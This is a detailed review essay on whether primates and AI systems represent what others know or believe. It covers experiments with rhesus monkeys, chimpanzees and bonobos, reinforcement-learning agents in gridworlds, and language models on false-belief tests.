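Suppose a man has to find food under one of three cups and does not know where it is. An observer who represents his ignorance will expect him to pick each cup about a third of the time, and perhaps to look for clues or ask. An observer with no idea what he knows will not expect this, since as far as she knows he might find the food at once or never try. Neither observer can predict which cup he will choose, so most experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

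The difference would be easier to see with 50 cups. An observer who represents the man's ignorance gives him a 1 in 50 chance of finding the food on his first try, and should be surprised if he succeeds. The other observer has no reason to be surprised.

The competitive feeding results do not show whether a chimpanzee thinks of a rival as ignorant. A subordinate can avoid the food her rival knows about and take whatever is left without thinking about what he doesn't know. Horschler and colleagues point to a similar gap in the evidence on deception, where primates avoid giving information to rivals but do not seem to hide it in order to make them ignorant.

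Horschler and colleagues designed the first explicit test of awareness relations. They showed 144 rhesus monkeys on Cayo Santiago a small stage with two boxes and a plastic lemon. An experimenter watched the lemon roll into one box, and then a screen blocked his view. For some monkeys, the lemon then rolled out and straight back in, while for others the box flipped open and shut and the lemon stayed still. The monkeys could see the lemon for about two seconds in both conditions. The screen then came down, and the experimenter reached into either the box with the lemon or the empty one and held still for ten seconds.

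After the box had moved, monkeys looked for an average of 3.2 seconds at an incorrect reach and 2.3 seconds at a correct one (P = 0.04). They seemed to expect him to know where the lemon was. After the lemon had moved, they looked for 3.5 seconds at an incorrect reach and 3.6 seconds at a correct one (P = 0.68). The result with the moving box was only just significant, but a second experiment reproduced both findings with 199 monkeys, a different object and movements in the opposite directions.

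The experimenter was right about the lemon's location in every case, so a monkey that tracked his beliefs or registrations should always have expected a correct reach. The monkeys did not always show this expectation, which is good evidence against both accounts for these monkeys. It is less clear evidence for awareness relations. A person who doesn't see an object move away and return is right about its location partly by luck, so a monkey that represented knowledge might also have stopped treating the experimenter as knowing where the lemon was. The monkeys may also have found a lemon that rolls about by itself so interesting that they stared whatever he did next. On average, they looked longer at both the correct and the incorrect reach after the lemon had moved than at the incorrect reach after the box had moved.

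The experiments with a third box are better evidence that monkeys make no prediction about what a mistaken person will do, rather than thinking two outcomes equally likely. *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, by Royka, Horschler and colleagues, reports three studies with 419 monkeys in all. In the first, the experimenter stared at the third box while an apple was moved without his seeing it, so the monkeys might have thought he was interested in that box. In the second, he first saw that the third box was empty, and the monkeys still showed no surprise when he reached into it.

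In the third study he watched every movement of the apple. The monkeys now looked longer when he reached into either wrong box than when he reached into the correct one, so the third box did not confuse them. But this control also removed the screen, which made the events easier to follow. Horschler's monkeys had coped with a screen when only the box moved, so the screen is less likely to have caused the failure.

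Surprisingly, the monkeys in the second study also no longer seemed to expect the experimenter to avoid the empty box, even though nothing about that box had changed. Royka and colleagues argue that the monkeys must have dropped their whole record of what the experimenter knew, not just the part about the apple. They add that having no expectation may be more useful than having a wrong one.

In gaze experiments, apes and macaques look towards the place where a person with a false belief should search, which is harder to explain under this theory. Royka and colleagues suggest that some representations might guide attention without supporting a real prediction. This could reconcile the results with the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a monkey that looked to the right place would no longer count as having predicted anything.

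### Comparing the theories with models

It is hard to tell an animal with a limited understanding from one that understands well but often does not use that understanding. Suppose a chimpanzee knows what its rival can see, but uses this knowledge on only a fifth of trials and guesses between two foods on the rest. It will choose the safe food 60 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). A chimpanzee with a cruder understanding could do equally well by using it more often.

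Horschler, Berke and colleagues, in *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind*, dealt with this by turning theories of primate social cognition into computer models. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, report that there were seven models of varying complexity. Each model could also vary in how much the animal relied on its inferences about another's mind. A conference version of the work, *Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking*, compared such models with the results of many published experiments on what primates understand about seeing. Several competing theories could account for the animals' performance, so the comparison did not single out one kind of representation.

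Another approach is to ask which kind of representation would be worth having. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025) found that agents with limited resources do better by tracking what others know than by tracking what others believe. Michelson and colleagues report that this also reproduced patterns of success and failure seen in primates and young children.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could be so. Suppose food may be in any of eight places. An animal needs one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, to record whether a rival knows where the food is. It needs three bits to record where the rival *thinks* the food is, because three yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2³ = 8 places. For five rivals and ten pieces of food, that makes 50 bits for knowledge and 150 for belief.

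The extra 100 bits help only when a rival is mistaken, because otherwise the rival will go where the food is. If rivals are mistaken in one encounter out of 20, the animal stores three times as much information to improve its predictions 5 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, an animal that often moves food when others aren't watching, as scrub-jays do, would gain more from tracking false beliefs. Arguments of this kind can explain why a limited ability might evolve, but they can't show whether a particular species has it.

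### Warning others about snakes

An animal can exploit a rival's ignorance, but it may also want to inform a relative or friend. Studying how animals warn each other of danger is therefore another way to test whether they recognise what others do not know.

For *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), Crockford, Wittig and colleagues placed model vipers in the path of 33 chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest. Real vipers are well camouflaged and can stay in one place for weeks, so a chimpanzee that finds one has good reason to tell its group, as Crockford explained to the Max Planck Society. The chimpanzees were more likely to give alarm calls when they were with others that had not seen the snake or had not been present for earlier alarm calls. Measures of a chimpanzee's own arousal did not significantly explain whether it called.

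A chimpanzee whose companions have not seen a snake has often only just found it, so its extra calls might express its own fright. Chimpanzees that already knew about the snake did call more to companions that had only heard alarm calls than to companions that had seen the snake. But this comparison rested on few cases, and in all of them a chimpanzee was walking towards the snake, so the callers may have been responding to the chimpanzee's approach.

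Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, re-examined the recordings to see what the chimpanzees did besides calling. In 14 of 37 cases, the chimpanzee moved to where it could see both the snake and its companions, then looked back and forth between them. The researchers called this marking. Chimpanzees marked more when the others had not seen the snake, and also when a close companion was present. They marked for an average of 55 seconds before another chimpanzee saw the snake and 15 seconds afterwards. They never stopped before the other chimpanzee had seen the snake, but they usually stopped before that chimpanzee had moved away.

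The signals helped other chimpanzees avoid the snake. When the first chimpanzee neither called nor marked, another passed within a metre of the snake, close enough for a real one to bite, in 6 of 15 cases. None came that close in the 22 cases with a signal.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed the other animal. Ten chimpanzees walking along a path heard a familiar group member's call from a hidden loudspeaker. The call was either an alert hoo, which chimpanzees give at threats such as snakes, or a similar-sounding rest hoo, which is unrelated to danger. They came upon a model snake an average of about 26 seconds later. A chimpanzee that had heard an alert hoo could infer that the caller knew about the snake.

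The chimpanzees gave more alert hoos of their own after hearing a recorded rest hoo than after a recorded alert hoo (P = 0.009), and were more likely to mark the snake's position for the unseen companion (P = 0.009). They got no further sign of the companion after the recorded call, so they could not have been reacting to what it was doing.

Hearing an alert hoo might have prepared the chimpanzees for the snake and made it less frightening. Crockford and colleagues think this unlikely because the chimpanzees looked at the snake for about as long in both conditions. After a rest hoo, they also left longer gaps between their calls, whereas a more frightened animal might call faster. They may have paused to listen for the companion. The timing results come from very few trials, though, since the experiment had only 21 and the chimpanzees did not call in all of them.

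Crockford and colleagues could not completely rule out learned associations between snakes and how others behave. They also thought that a chimpanzee might see its companion as in danger but not as ignorant. Danger and ignorance are hard to separate here because a hidden snake is dangerous mainly to those that do not know it is there.

Later field experiments have given mixed results. In the snake tests described in *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos*, chimpanzees in Taï Forest, Ivory Coast, and bonobos at LuiKotale called more when others seemed unaware of the snake. Sooty mangabeys, a species of monkey, did not adjust their calls in this way in a similar test in Taï Forest. *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* suggests that the reason may be a difference between monkeys and apes, or only that most of the monkeys tested were young.

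Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to inform others*, showed chimpanzees a large mechanical spider. They chose a threat that no chimpanzee had met before because experience with real snakes could have taught some animals when to call. Nine males first saw the spider alone. Four then saw it alone again, and the other five saw it with companions nearby.

On the second occasion, three of the five chimpanzees with companions called, as did one of the four without, but the difference was not significant. Those with companions looked at the spider for significantly longer (18.8 seconds compared with 9.75). But none of the companions had ever seen the spider, so the chimpanzees might have responded to their presence rather than their ignorance. The researchers had also put the males that were more often alone in the group tested alone, which could explain some of the difference.

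### Three bonobos and a barrier

In the forest, researchers cannot control what a companion has seen or how it behaves. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, ran a preregistered laboratory test, with the plan recorded in advance. They tested three male bonobos: Nyota (aged 25), Kanzi (43) and Teco (13).

Each bonobo sat across a table from a person who acted as his partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second experimenter hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

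The bonobos first learned that the partner would help if he could. In four sessions of 12 trials, the partner watched the food being hidden, as the bonobos did, and then revealed it either immediately or after five seconds. The bonobos did not need to point in these sessions and seldom did.

In the test, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the food was being hidden. The barrier was solid on ignorance trials and had a window on knowledge trials, through which the partner watched. An experimenter then removed the barrier. The partner looked over the cups twice, wondered aloud where the food was and waited ten seconds before choosing, whether or not the bonobo pointed. Each bonobo had 24 ignorance trials and 24 knowledge trials over eight sessions. These trials were mixed with 72 like the earliest ones, in which there was no barrier and the partner revealed the food immediately.

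The bonobos pointed more often on ignorance trials, when the partner had not seen the hiding, than on knowledge trials, when the partner had. The odds of pointing on a knowledge trial were 0.29 times the odds on an ignorance trial (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67, P = 0.004). At that ratio, a bonobo that pointed on 80 per cent of ignorance trials would point on about 54 per cent of knowledge trials. The bonobos also pointed sooner on ignorance trials (P = 0.005). Slashdot's *Bonobos Can Tell When They Know Something You Don't* reports that, on average, they pointed about 1.5 seconds sooner and on about 20 per cent more trials when the partner had not seen the hiding. When they pointed, they chose the right cup more often than expected by chance in both conditions.

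Pointing at food can look much like reaching for it, so Townrow and Krupenye ran a further experiment comparing how often Nyota pointed when an ignorant partner was there and when nobody was. He pointed significantly more when the partner was there, which suggests that he meant the gesture for somebody. Kanzi and Teco did not take part in this control.

The design excludes several simpler explanations. No snake or other threat could frighten the bonobos into signalling, and the partner behaved the same way on both kinds of trial once the barrier was gone, so the bonobos had to use what had happened during the hiding. But Townrow and Krupenye acknowledge that the bonobos could have done this by reading behaviour, since the partner had visibly watched the hiding in one condition and not in the other. A rule such as "point if he could not face the cups" would be enough to explain the pointing.

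Another limit is that the experiment tested only three bonobos. Although 48 trials each provide good evidence about these individuals, they provide little about bonobos in general. Crockford, who was not involved, told Michigan Public (2025) that she would like to see more individuals tested, but called the study a valuable contribution and noted that at least two of the three showed the effect.

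These bonobos were also unusual. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists Kanzi and Nyota among the apes already known to point in order to inform people, and says that nearly all apes trained in language or raised in homes will point when asked where something is. The partner's question may therefore have prompted the bonobos to point, but it cannot explain why they pointed more on ignorance trials, because he asked it on both kinds of trial.

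Crockford and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which captive apes pointed more for caregivers who did not know where a tool or food was than for caregivers who did. The bonobo experiment mainly adds better control over what the partner had seen and how he behaved.

### The captive and the key

Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent ignorance in some form, and that this counts against the view that apes have only awareness relations. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, disagreed. They ask the reader to imagine being chained in a dungeon by a witch, with the key lying outside a nearby window. A stranger walks past. The captive does not know what the stranger knows, but bangs on the window and points to the key because this might lead the stranger to use it.

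A bonobo could point for the same reason. On a knowledge trial, it represents the partner as aware of where the food is, so it expects him to pick the right cup and has little need to point. On an ignorance trial, it doesn't represent what he knows and can't predict what he will do. Pointing makes him more likely to choose the right cup. The bonobo would then behave as Townrow and Krupenye found, without thinking of the partner as ignorant.

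Townrow and Krupenye had partly anticipated this objection. They argued that if bonobos normally point, and hold back only when they notice that a partner knows where the food is, the bonobos should have pointed often during familiarisation, but they did not. This reply is weak because the partner had watched the hiding on every familiarisation trial and often revealed the food immediately. The low rate of pointing in those trials does not show what bonobos do with a partner they know nothing about.

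Royka and Santos want evidence that bonobos expect an ignorant person to do something in particular. If the passer-by were a friend who knew nothing about the witch, the captive would expect the friend to ask questions, and would be astonished if the friend's first guess was that a witch was responsible. Similarly, researchers could test whether a bonobo expects an ignorant person to search for information, or is surprised when that person finds food in one of 50 hiding places on the first try.

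Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, answered that their result may already be partial evidence that the bonobos pointed because they expected an ignorant partner to miss the food. They also thought this explanation best fit other research, including the gaze and helping experiments in which apes seem to track false beliefs. But they agreed that their experiment alone could not rule out Royka and Santos's explanation, and they supported the proposed tests.

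They also suggested that each side might be right about different species. Monkeys may be limited to something like awareness relations, while apes can represent knowledge, ignorance and simple beliefs. Humans may understand more, such as mistakes about identity and beliefs that are true by luck. This would fit the contrast between Horschler's monkeys and the apes. But several of the ape results are small or mixed, and Hayashi and colleagues' macaques seemed to do better than the proposal predicts.

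### What the bonobos could have learned

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, raised a different objection. Following Dennett, he argued that a test of mindreading has to be new to the animal, because otherwise the animal may solve it by repeating what has been rewarded before. During familiarisation, the bonobos had learned that a person who watched the food being hidden would give it to them even if they did nothing. Knowledge trials were much the same, so the bonobos may simply have continued not to point.

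On ignorance trials, a bonobo that didn't point would get the food less often, because a partner guessing among three cups would find it only a third of the time. The bonobos might have learned from their rewards to point on these trials. Or they might have already known before the experiment that pointing at things gets people to hand them over, and stopped pointing only on trials where they had learned it was unnecessary.

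Townrow and Krupenye found no evidence that the bonobos learned during the test. This counts against the idea that they learned the difference from their rewards in the test, although slow learning is hard to detect in three animals with 24 trials of each kind. The result does not address Tauzin's point about familiarisation. However, his explanation depends on the bonobos noticing what familiarisation and the knowledge trials had in common. Both kinds of test trial had a barrier and a ten-second wait, unlike familiarisation. Knowledge trials resembled familiarisation more closely than ignorance trials did, mainly because the partner had watched the food being hidden. The bonobos would therefore still have been tracking what he saw, but as a cue they had learned to associate with getting food.

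Tauzin and his colleagues had contrary results from a task they had given to apes and later to human infants. The subjects had to change how they pointed to show where something was, without having practised this. Both groups could adjust their pointing, but only the infants did so to give more useful information to someone who was ignorant or mistaken. Tauzin thinks this ability may be specific to humans, and notes that his studies tested considerably more individuals than the bonobo experiment did.

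In their original article, Townrow and Krupenye argue that apes need the right conditions to show this ability. In most pointing tasks with captive apes, the person knows where the food is and the ape only has to make its choice clear, so it has little reason to think about what the person knows. The familiarisation trials in Townrow and Krupenye's study taught the bonobos that an informed partner would help without prompting. This training makes it possible to explain the result by reward, but it may also have been necessary to give the bonobos a reason to care what the partner knew.

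A test could separate these explanations by changing how the partner gets his information. After the same familiarisation, he might not see the food being hidden but hear which cup it went under, or feel under the cups while the bonobo watched. A bonobo that had learned only to stay still when the partner had watched the hiding should point, while one that represented his knowledge should have no reason to.

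For decades, chimpanzees did badly when people pointed to hidden food for them, which led many researchers to conclude that they do not understand that somebody is trying to help. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, found that nine chimpanzees could use such points if the person also called their names and made chimpanzee food calls, but failed without these sounds. The experiment tested whether chimpanzees use information, not whether they give it to those who lack it, so it does not contradict Tauzin's results. But it does make failure in one kind of pointing task weaker evidence that an ape lacks the underlying ability.

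Kanzi has since died, so nobody can repeat the experiment with the same three bonobos. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Bonobos Play Pretend?* reported in 2026 that Kanzi had also appeared able to identify pretend objects in research that Krupenye co-authored. If he could, at least one ape was able to keep track of a situation that he did not take to be real. Representing a false belief requires this ability, but it also requires connecting that situation with what somebody else thinks.

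## Neural networks given the animal tests, 2018–2025

Researchers can list every situation a simulated agent has met and inspect every number inside it, whereas animals come to these tests with years of unrecorded experience. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, add that researchers can also report exactly what such an agent perceives. They warn that passing a test does not necessarily show that a machine has a specific skill, and that the same is true of animals.

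The agents in these studies run on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the network's outputs. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) saw another advantage of such networks in that researchers can add or change one component at a time. They thought the competitive feeding test was particularly suitable because its goal, getting food, is easy to specify.

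Many of the agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, that depends on the outcome. Over many attempts, the agent becomes more likely to take the actions that lead to more reward.

### A network that predicts mistakes

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built ToMnet, a network that watched other agents and predicted what they would do. The agents moved around a gridworld, a simple maze made of squares. They had learned by reinforcement to reach a star and then go to one of four coloured objects, and different agents preferred different objects. Each agent could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it but could remember what it had passed.

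ToMnet had three parts. The first summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier mazes, the second summarised what it had done so far in the current maze, and the third used both summaries to predict the agent's next moves. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

To give the agents false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues made the coloured objects swap places about one in ten times that an agent stepped on the star. An agent that could see the swap changed course, while one that could not kept to its original course.

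The researchers then staged a version of the Sally–Anne test. An agent that preferred the blue object passed it on the way to the star, and the object sometimes moved as the agent reached the star. The agent could see only two squares away, so it noticed that the object had gone only if the old location was within that range. Otherwise it headed back there. ToMnet was shown the whole maze, even when the agent had missed the object moving, so its predictions would have been wrong if it had relied on the object's actual location. It predicted that agents would turn back only when the old location was out of sight. When agents had different ranges of vision, it estimated each agent's range from its earlier behaviour.

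A version of ToMnet trained without any swaps showed the same pattern, which surprised the researchers. It could not have memorised how agents behave after swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a network can learn to allow for false beliefs simply from the behaviour of competent agents that see only part of their world.

ToMnet may have learned a simpler rule based on distance. In a maze where nothing ever swaps, an agent's next step depends mostly on what is near it and where it has already been. A network that had learned this would barely change its predictions after a distant change, without tracking who had seen it. ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to what agents could see, and wrongly predicted that some changes outside their view would affect them. These errors would fit a distance rule, but they could also come from an imprecise estimate of the agents' vision. Even a perfect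 score would not have shown that ToMnet represented beliefs, because tracking registrations leads to the same predictions.

A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reported a repeat of the main experiments with a similar network. This network also made accurate predictions, but the paper attributed them mainly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which involved false beliefs. That explanation does not apply to the original network that was trained without swaps. The paper also notes that such networks need millions of training examples, whereas young children show some of these abilities spontaneously.

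Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledged that they had worked only in gridworlds, that ToMnet had full information about them, and that it was not itself an agent with anything to gain. They had also trained a version to report where an agent believed each object to be, but they had to supply the agents' own estimates as correct answers, and nobody can give a chimpanzee a similar list of its rivals' beliefs.

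### Food that a rival can see

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) addressed some of these limits in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* by making the learner a competitor with a restricted view. They simulated a simplified version of the chimpanzee feeding contest. A subordinate agent started at the left edge of a grid. A dominant agent and one piece of food appeared at random positions within a five-by-five area, and each agent could see everything in the half of the grid in front of it.

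The subordinate received a reward of +1000 for eating food the dominant could not see and −1000 for eating food the dominant could see. The penalty represented the punishment a real dominant might inflict. Each time step also subtracted 0.1, and a trial ended when the subordinate ate the food or after 100 steps, so a subordinate that left the food alone lost at most 10.

Training lasted 20 million steps, or at least 200,000 trials. The best agent then took the food in 93.38 per cent of cases where the dominant could not see it, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of cases where the dominant could. Both figures are needed because an agent that never ate would score perfectly on the second.

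The agent's success depended heavily on how it received information and controlled its movements. The best agent saw things relative to itself, for example as ahead or to the left, and moved in the same terms. Other versions used a fixed map and compass directions for vision, movement or both, and the worst of them took the safe food only about a third of the time. But when the researchers trained networks only to judge whether the dominant could see the food, without having to move, those using the map learned faster. They were over 90 per cent accurate after four passes through the training examples, while those that saw things relative to themselves reached only about 83 per cent after 20. An agent can therefore have information in a form that makes it easy to judge what a rival sees, but still struggle to act on that judgement. An animal that fails a feeding contest may have the same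 difficulty.

Labash and colleagues also examined the trained networks' internal activity using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from that activity. In three of the four versions, the probe reliably detected whether the dominant saw the food. Its accuracy rose in deeper layers, peaked in the middle or later layers, and fell slightly near the output.

The researchers had thus found something like an intervening variable, a single yes-or-no fact that they could read from the network's activity across thousands of different arrangements of dominant and food. With chimpanzees, researchers can only guess from behaviour that such a variable exists. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the activity and seeing whether the choice changes, as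 later work on language models has done.

The probe also cannot show whether the variable stands for seeing. The grid had no barriers, so the dominant saw the food exactly when the food was in front of it. A probe trained on "the dominant sees the food" would therefore give the same answers as one trained on "the food is in front of the dominant".

The dominant also never moved or tried to take the food, so the subordinate had no behaviour to learn to predict. The task would have been the same if the researchers had replaced the dominant with a lamp that poisoned any food its light fell on. The subordinate tracked what the dominant could see, but it did not need to treat the dominant as an agent.

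Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is judging what someone else can see, from level 2, which is judging how it looks to them. Labash and colleagues claimed only level 0 for their agents, meaning level 1 behaviour "after extensive training" on the same task. Hare and colleagues' chimpanzees had no such training and also had to take account of barriers, whereas the simulated subordinate needed only the dominant's position and orientation and the position of the food.

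### Two treats and five boxes

To find out whether a network has learned more than the answers to one task, researchers need to test it in situations that call for different answers. Penn and Povinelli's staged feeding test offers a way to do this. In 2022, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues turned it into a gridworld called Standoff in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*. The rival is a puppet that follows fixed rules and stores the locations of the treats it has seen, so researchers know exactly what it "believes" and what it will do.

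Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues reported the first results in *Standoff* (2024). In each trial, a large treat and a small treat go into two of five boxes while the player and its rival watch from opposite sides. One or both treats may then move to other boxes. An opaque wall may block the rival's view of any of these events. The player sees everything, including the wall, and then chooses a box. The rival goes for the best treat it knows about and wins any box they both choose.

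As in the chimpanzee contests, the rival can be uninformed or misinformed, but here its knowledge of each treat can vary separately. Suppose the large treat goes into the left box while a wall blocks the rival's view, and the rival then sees the small treat go into the right box. The wall blocks its view again while the treats swap places. The rival now goes to the right box expecting the small treat, but the large one is there. The player should take the small treat from the left box, even though the rival does not know that the large one exists. A player following the rule "take the large treat if the rival doesn't know about it" would lose.

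The researchers generated 47,040 trials by varying the events, their timing and the boxes. They trained a small network with a memory for sequences by showing it the correct box for each trial, whereas Labash and colleagues' experiment used trial and error. The network got at least 97 per cent of trials right in the kinds of situation it had been trained on. After training on every kind, it could give the right answer when rivals were uninformed or misinformed, although it had no component designed to represent beliefs.

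The network did much worse when the researchers left some situations out of its training. One version learned only from trials with no rival or a fully informed one, which correspond to the first two stages of Penn and Povinelli's test. It did not generalise well to any of the situations with uninformed or misinformed rivals.

A player alone should take the large treat, and a player facing a fully informed rival should take the small one. A network can therefore get every training trial right by detecting whether a rival is present, without using information about the wall. If an uninformed rival then appears, this rule still selects the small treat, although the large one may be safe. More generally, the networks did well in new situations where the correct treat was usually the same size as in training, and badly elsewhere. Michelson and colleagues concluded that the networks tended to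 learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

One of the hardest situations involved a rival that did not know about the large treat and was wrong about where the small one was. The rival would go to a box without the small treat, but in 34.5 per cent of these trials that box contained the large one. The player therefore had to work out both that the rival was wrong and which wrong box it would choose, as in a false-belief test.

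The networks' difficulties did not resemble those of the chimpanzees. Hare and colleagues' chimpanzees had failed when a rival knew about only one of two hidden pieces of food. If the networks had found these mixed cases similarly difficult, training on them should have prepared the networks well for cases in which the rival knew the same amount about both pieces. On average, transfer from the equal-knowledge cases to the mixed cases was about 10 percentage points better than the reverse, although the results varied widely. A network can thus learn to pass a chimpanzee test without being a good model of how chimpanzees pass it.

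The test of generalisation was also harsh. The networks started with no knowledge of walls, rivals or food, and the first two stages never showed them how a rival behaves when it has missed something. A chimpanzee comes to the feeding contest after years of watching others fail to find things, so its success on the first trial does not show that it could have worked out the effect of a barrier from the contest alone.

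### Sharing parts between self and other

In 2025, Michelson and colleagues broke the Standoff task into parts to find out which were hard to learn. One chain of parts computes what the player has seen, where it should think the treats are and which box it should choose. A matching chain computes the same things for the rival, and the player uses the rival's predicted choice to make its own.

The researchers first wrote fixed rules for every component, and this program solved every trial. They then replaced components with small neural networks. The network for forming beliefs, for example, had fewer than 700 adjustable numbers. They trained these networks on limited sets of situations and tested the whole system on others. The networks learned only from whether the system chose the right box at the end, with no separate feedback about what the rival had seen or believed.

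Components that located the treats from the player's own point of view generalised almost perfectly, while the component for the rival's vision generalised worst. When trained only on simpler situations, the whole system chose correctly in just 40 to 52 per cent of the most complex trials, which included all those with misinformed rivals. Guessing among the five boxes would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

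This component only had to detect whether the wall was up at each of five moments, which is far simpler than recognising a gaze. But the training did little to reward this. The right choice does not depend on what a rival would have seen when no rival is present, and if the rival is always fully informed, the component can be correct by always indicating a clear view. The failure therefore reflects what the training rewarded as much as any difficulty in taking another's perspective.

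The researchers next tried to let the system learn about its rival from its own experience. They made matching components share connection strengths, so that what the system learned about forming its own beliefs would also apply to the rival's. This resembles experience projection, which Heyes's goggles were meant to test. The shared components learned from both points of view in one arrangement and only from the player's in another.

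Another problem was that the player always saw everything, so it had no experience of missing an event. In some versions, the researchers therefore hid events from it at random, raising the chance of this to 50 per cent halfway through training. The player formed several sets of beliefs from different partial views and combined them.

In this system, using the same components for oneself and others did not consistently help. It slightly improved generalisation for the components that made decisions, and for systems in which all the components learned together, but no version did consistently well on the most complex trials. Hiding events helped some components that located treats but sometimes made it harder to learn even the training trials. Michelson and colleagues note that they used very simple networks and that other designs might generalise better.

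The program with fixed rules generalised perfectly, and its workings are fully visible. It recorded which events the wall had hidden from the rival, stored where the rival had last seen each treat, and used this to predict the rival's choice. If that stored location counts as the rival's belief, the program has the kind of inner variable that Penn and Povinelli require for mindreading. But one could also describe the variable as a record of walls and boxes. Seeing how the program works does not settle which description is right, so the logical problem does not arise only because we cannot look inside a chimpanzee's head.

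### Passing a test after training on it

Other research has found similar failures to generalise. *The 3D-PC* (2024) tested people and image-recognition networks on judging another's viewpoint in natural scenes. People were nearly perfect on the basic task, while most networks were close to chance. After further training on that task, the networks came close to human performance but, unlike people, dropped to chance on a version designed to make visual shortcuts less useful. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Aru, Labash and colleagues argue that shortcuts can explain many of neural networks' apparent successes at theory of mind, because the tasks have been too narrow.

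An example with made-up numbers shows why generalisation is better evidence than success on familiar trials. Suppose one network has memorised which choices work in training, and another works out what its rival has seen. Both choose correctly on 97 per cent of familiar trials, so a correct choice there does not distinguish them. On new trials with five boxes, suppose the first network can only guess, and is right 20 per cent of the time, while the second still scores 97 per cent. A correct choice is then 4.85 times as likely from the second network (0.97 / 0.2), and three in a row are about 114 times as likely if the trials are independent.

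New trials are informative only if the rule the subject has already learned would lead to a different choice in them. The Standoff networks seemed to generalise whenever a rule they had already learned happened to give the correct answer. It also helps to look at the subject's first choices, before it can learn from the new trials, as Povinelli found when he re-examined his paper-bag data.

Researchers can check whether a situation is new to a network by searching its training data. This is easy for small networks trained from scratch on a single gridworld, but much harder for language models, whose training data can include published descriptions of the tests. With animals, researchers have to control experience from the start, as Heyes proposed with her goggles, or use something the animal is very unlikely to have met.

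## Language-model agents that adjust to what others can observe, 2023–2026

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and can turn it into an agent by letting it issue commands, such as opening a file or sending a message. Two agents might work on the same task and keep a shared log of their work. If one loses access to the log, the other may start including more information in its messages.

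How much an agent needs to tell a partner depends on what the log contains and whether the partner can read it. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), which deals with agents that hold different information, describes the gap between an agent's private knowledge and the public state as a set difference, which is everything the agent knows that is missing from the public state. For example, an agent might know that a file has moved and that its password has changed, while the log records only the move. The agent then needs to tell a partner that can read the log only about the password, but a partner that can't read it needs both facts.

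An agent that adjusts its messages in this way tracks what its partner can read, much as the subordinate chimpanzee tracks what her rival can see. It may represent the partner as knowing or not knowing what is in the log. But it may also have learned to write longer messages when its instructions contain words such as "no access". It may be continuing a familiar kind of story, since its training text includes many stories about people who missed something, as well as published false-belief tests. Adjusting its messages may also be a habit that its developers rewarded.

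*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on one set of false-belief questions from 32.6 to 81.6 per cent. The paper also lists rules that models produced. One is that people who last saw an object in one place will assume others last saw it there too. A model could apply such a rule without representing anybody's belief, and sceptics make the same argument about apes.

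### False-belief stories

Early tests of language models used written versions of the tests for children. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski first circulated a well-known study of this kind. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty false-belief tasks for it (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). The tasks were new, so the model could not simply remember the answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-old children do.

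Kosinski argued that either the tests are valid and language models have a theory of mind, or the models lack one and psychologists need to reconsider the tests. Tomer Ullman replied that a test can be valid for people and researchers can still doubt a machine that passes it, according to the summary of his view in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025).

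Ullman had shown that small changes to the stories could mislead GPT-3.5, an earlier model. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should think it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that she would believe the label. This suggests that its answer was based on the familiar story and not on what Sam could see.

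The mistake has other explanations. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. The model may therefore have been able to work out Sam's belief but failed to infer that she could see the popcorn. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on the altered stories, although the models' scores fell further. The same team reported that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on several standard tests, but many of those tests may have been in its training text.

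Later models answer nearly all questions about the older stories correctly. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions from 46 kinds of task. Accuracy on items from existing tests clustered around 90 to 100 per cent. On tasks about what another person perceives, however, median accuracy was about 20 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and some might have done better if they had been allowed to.

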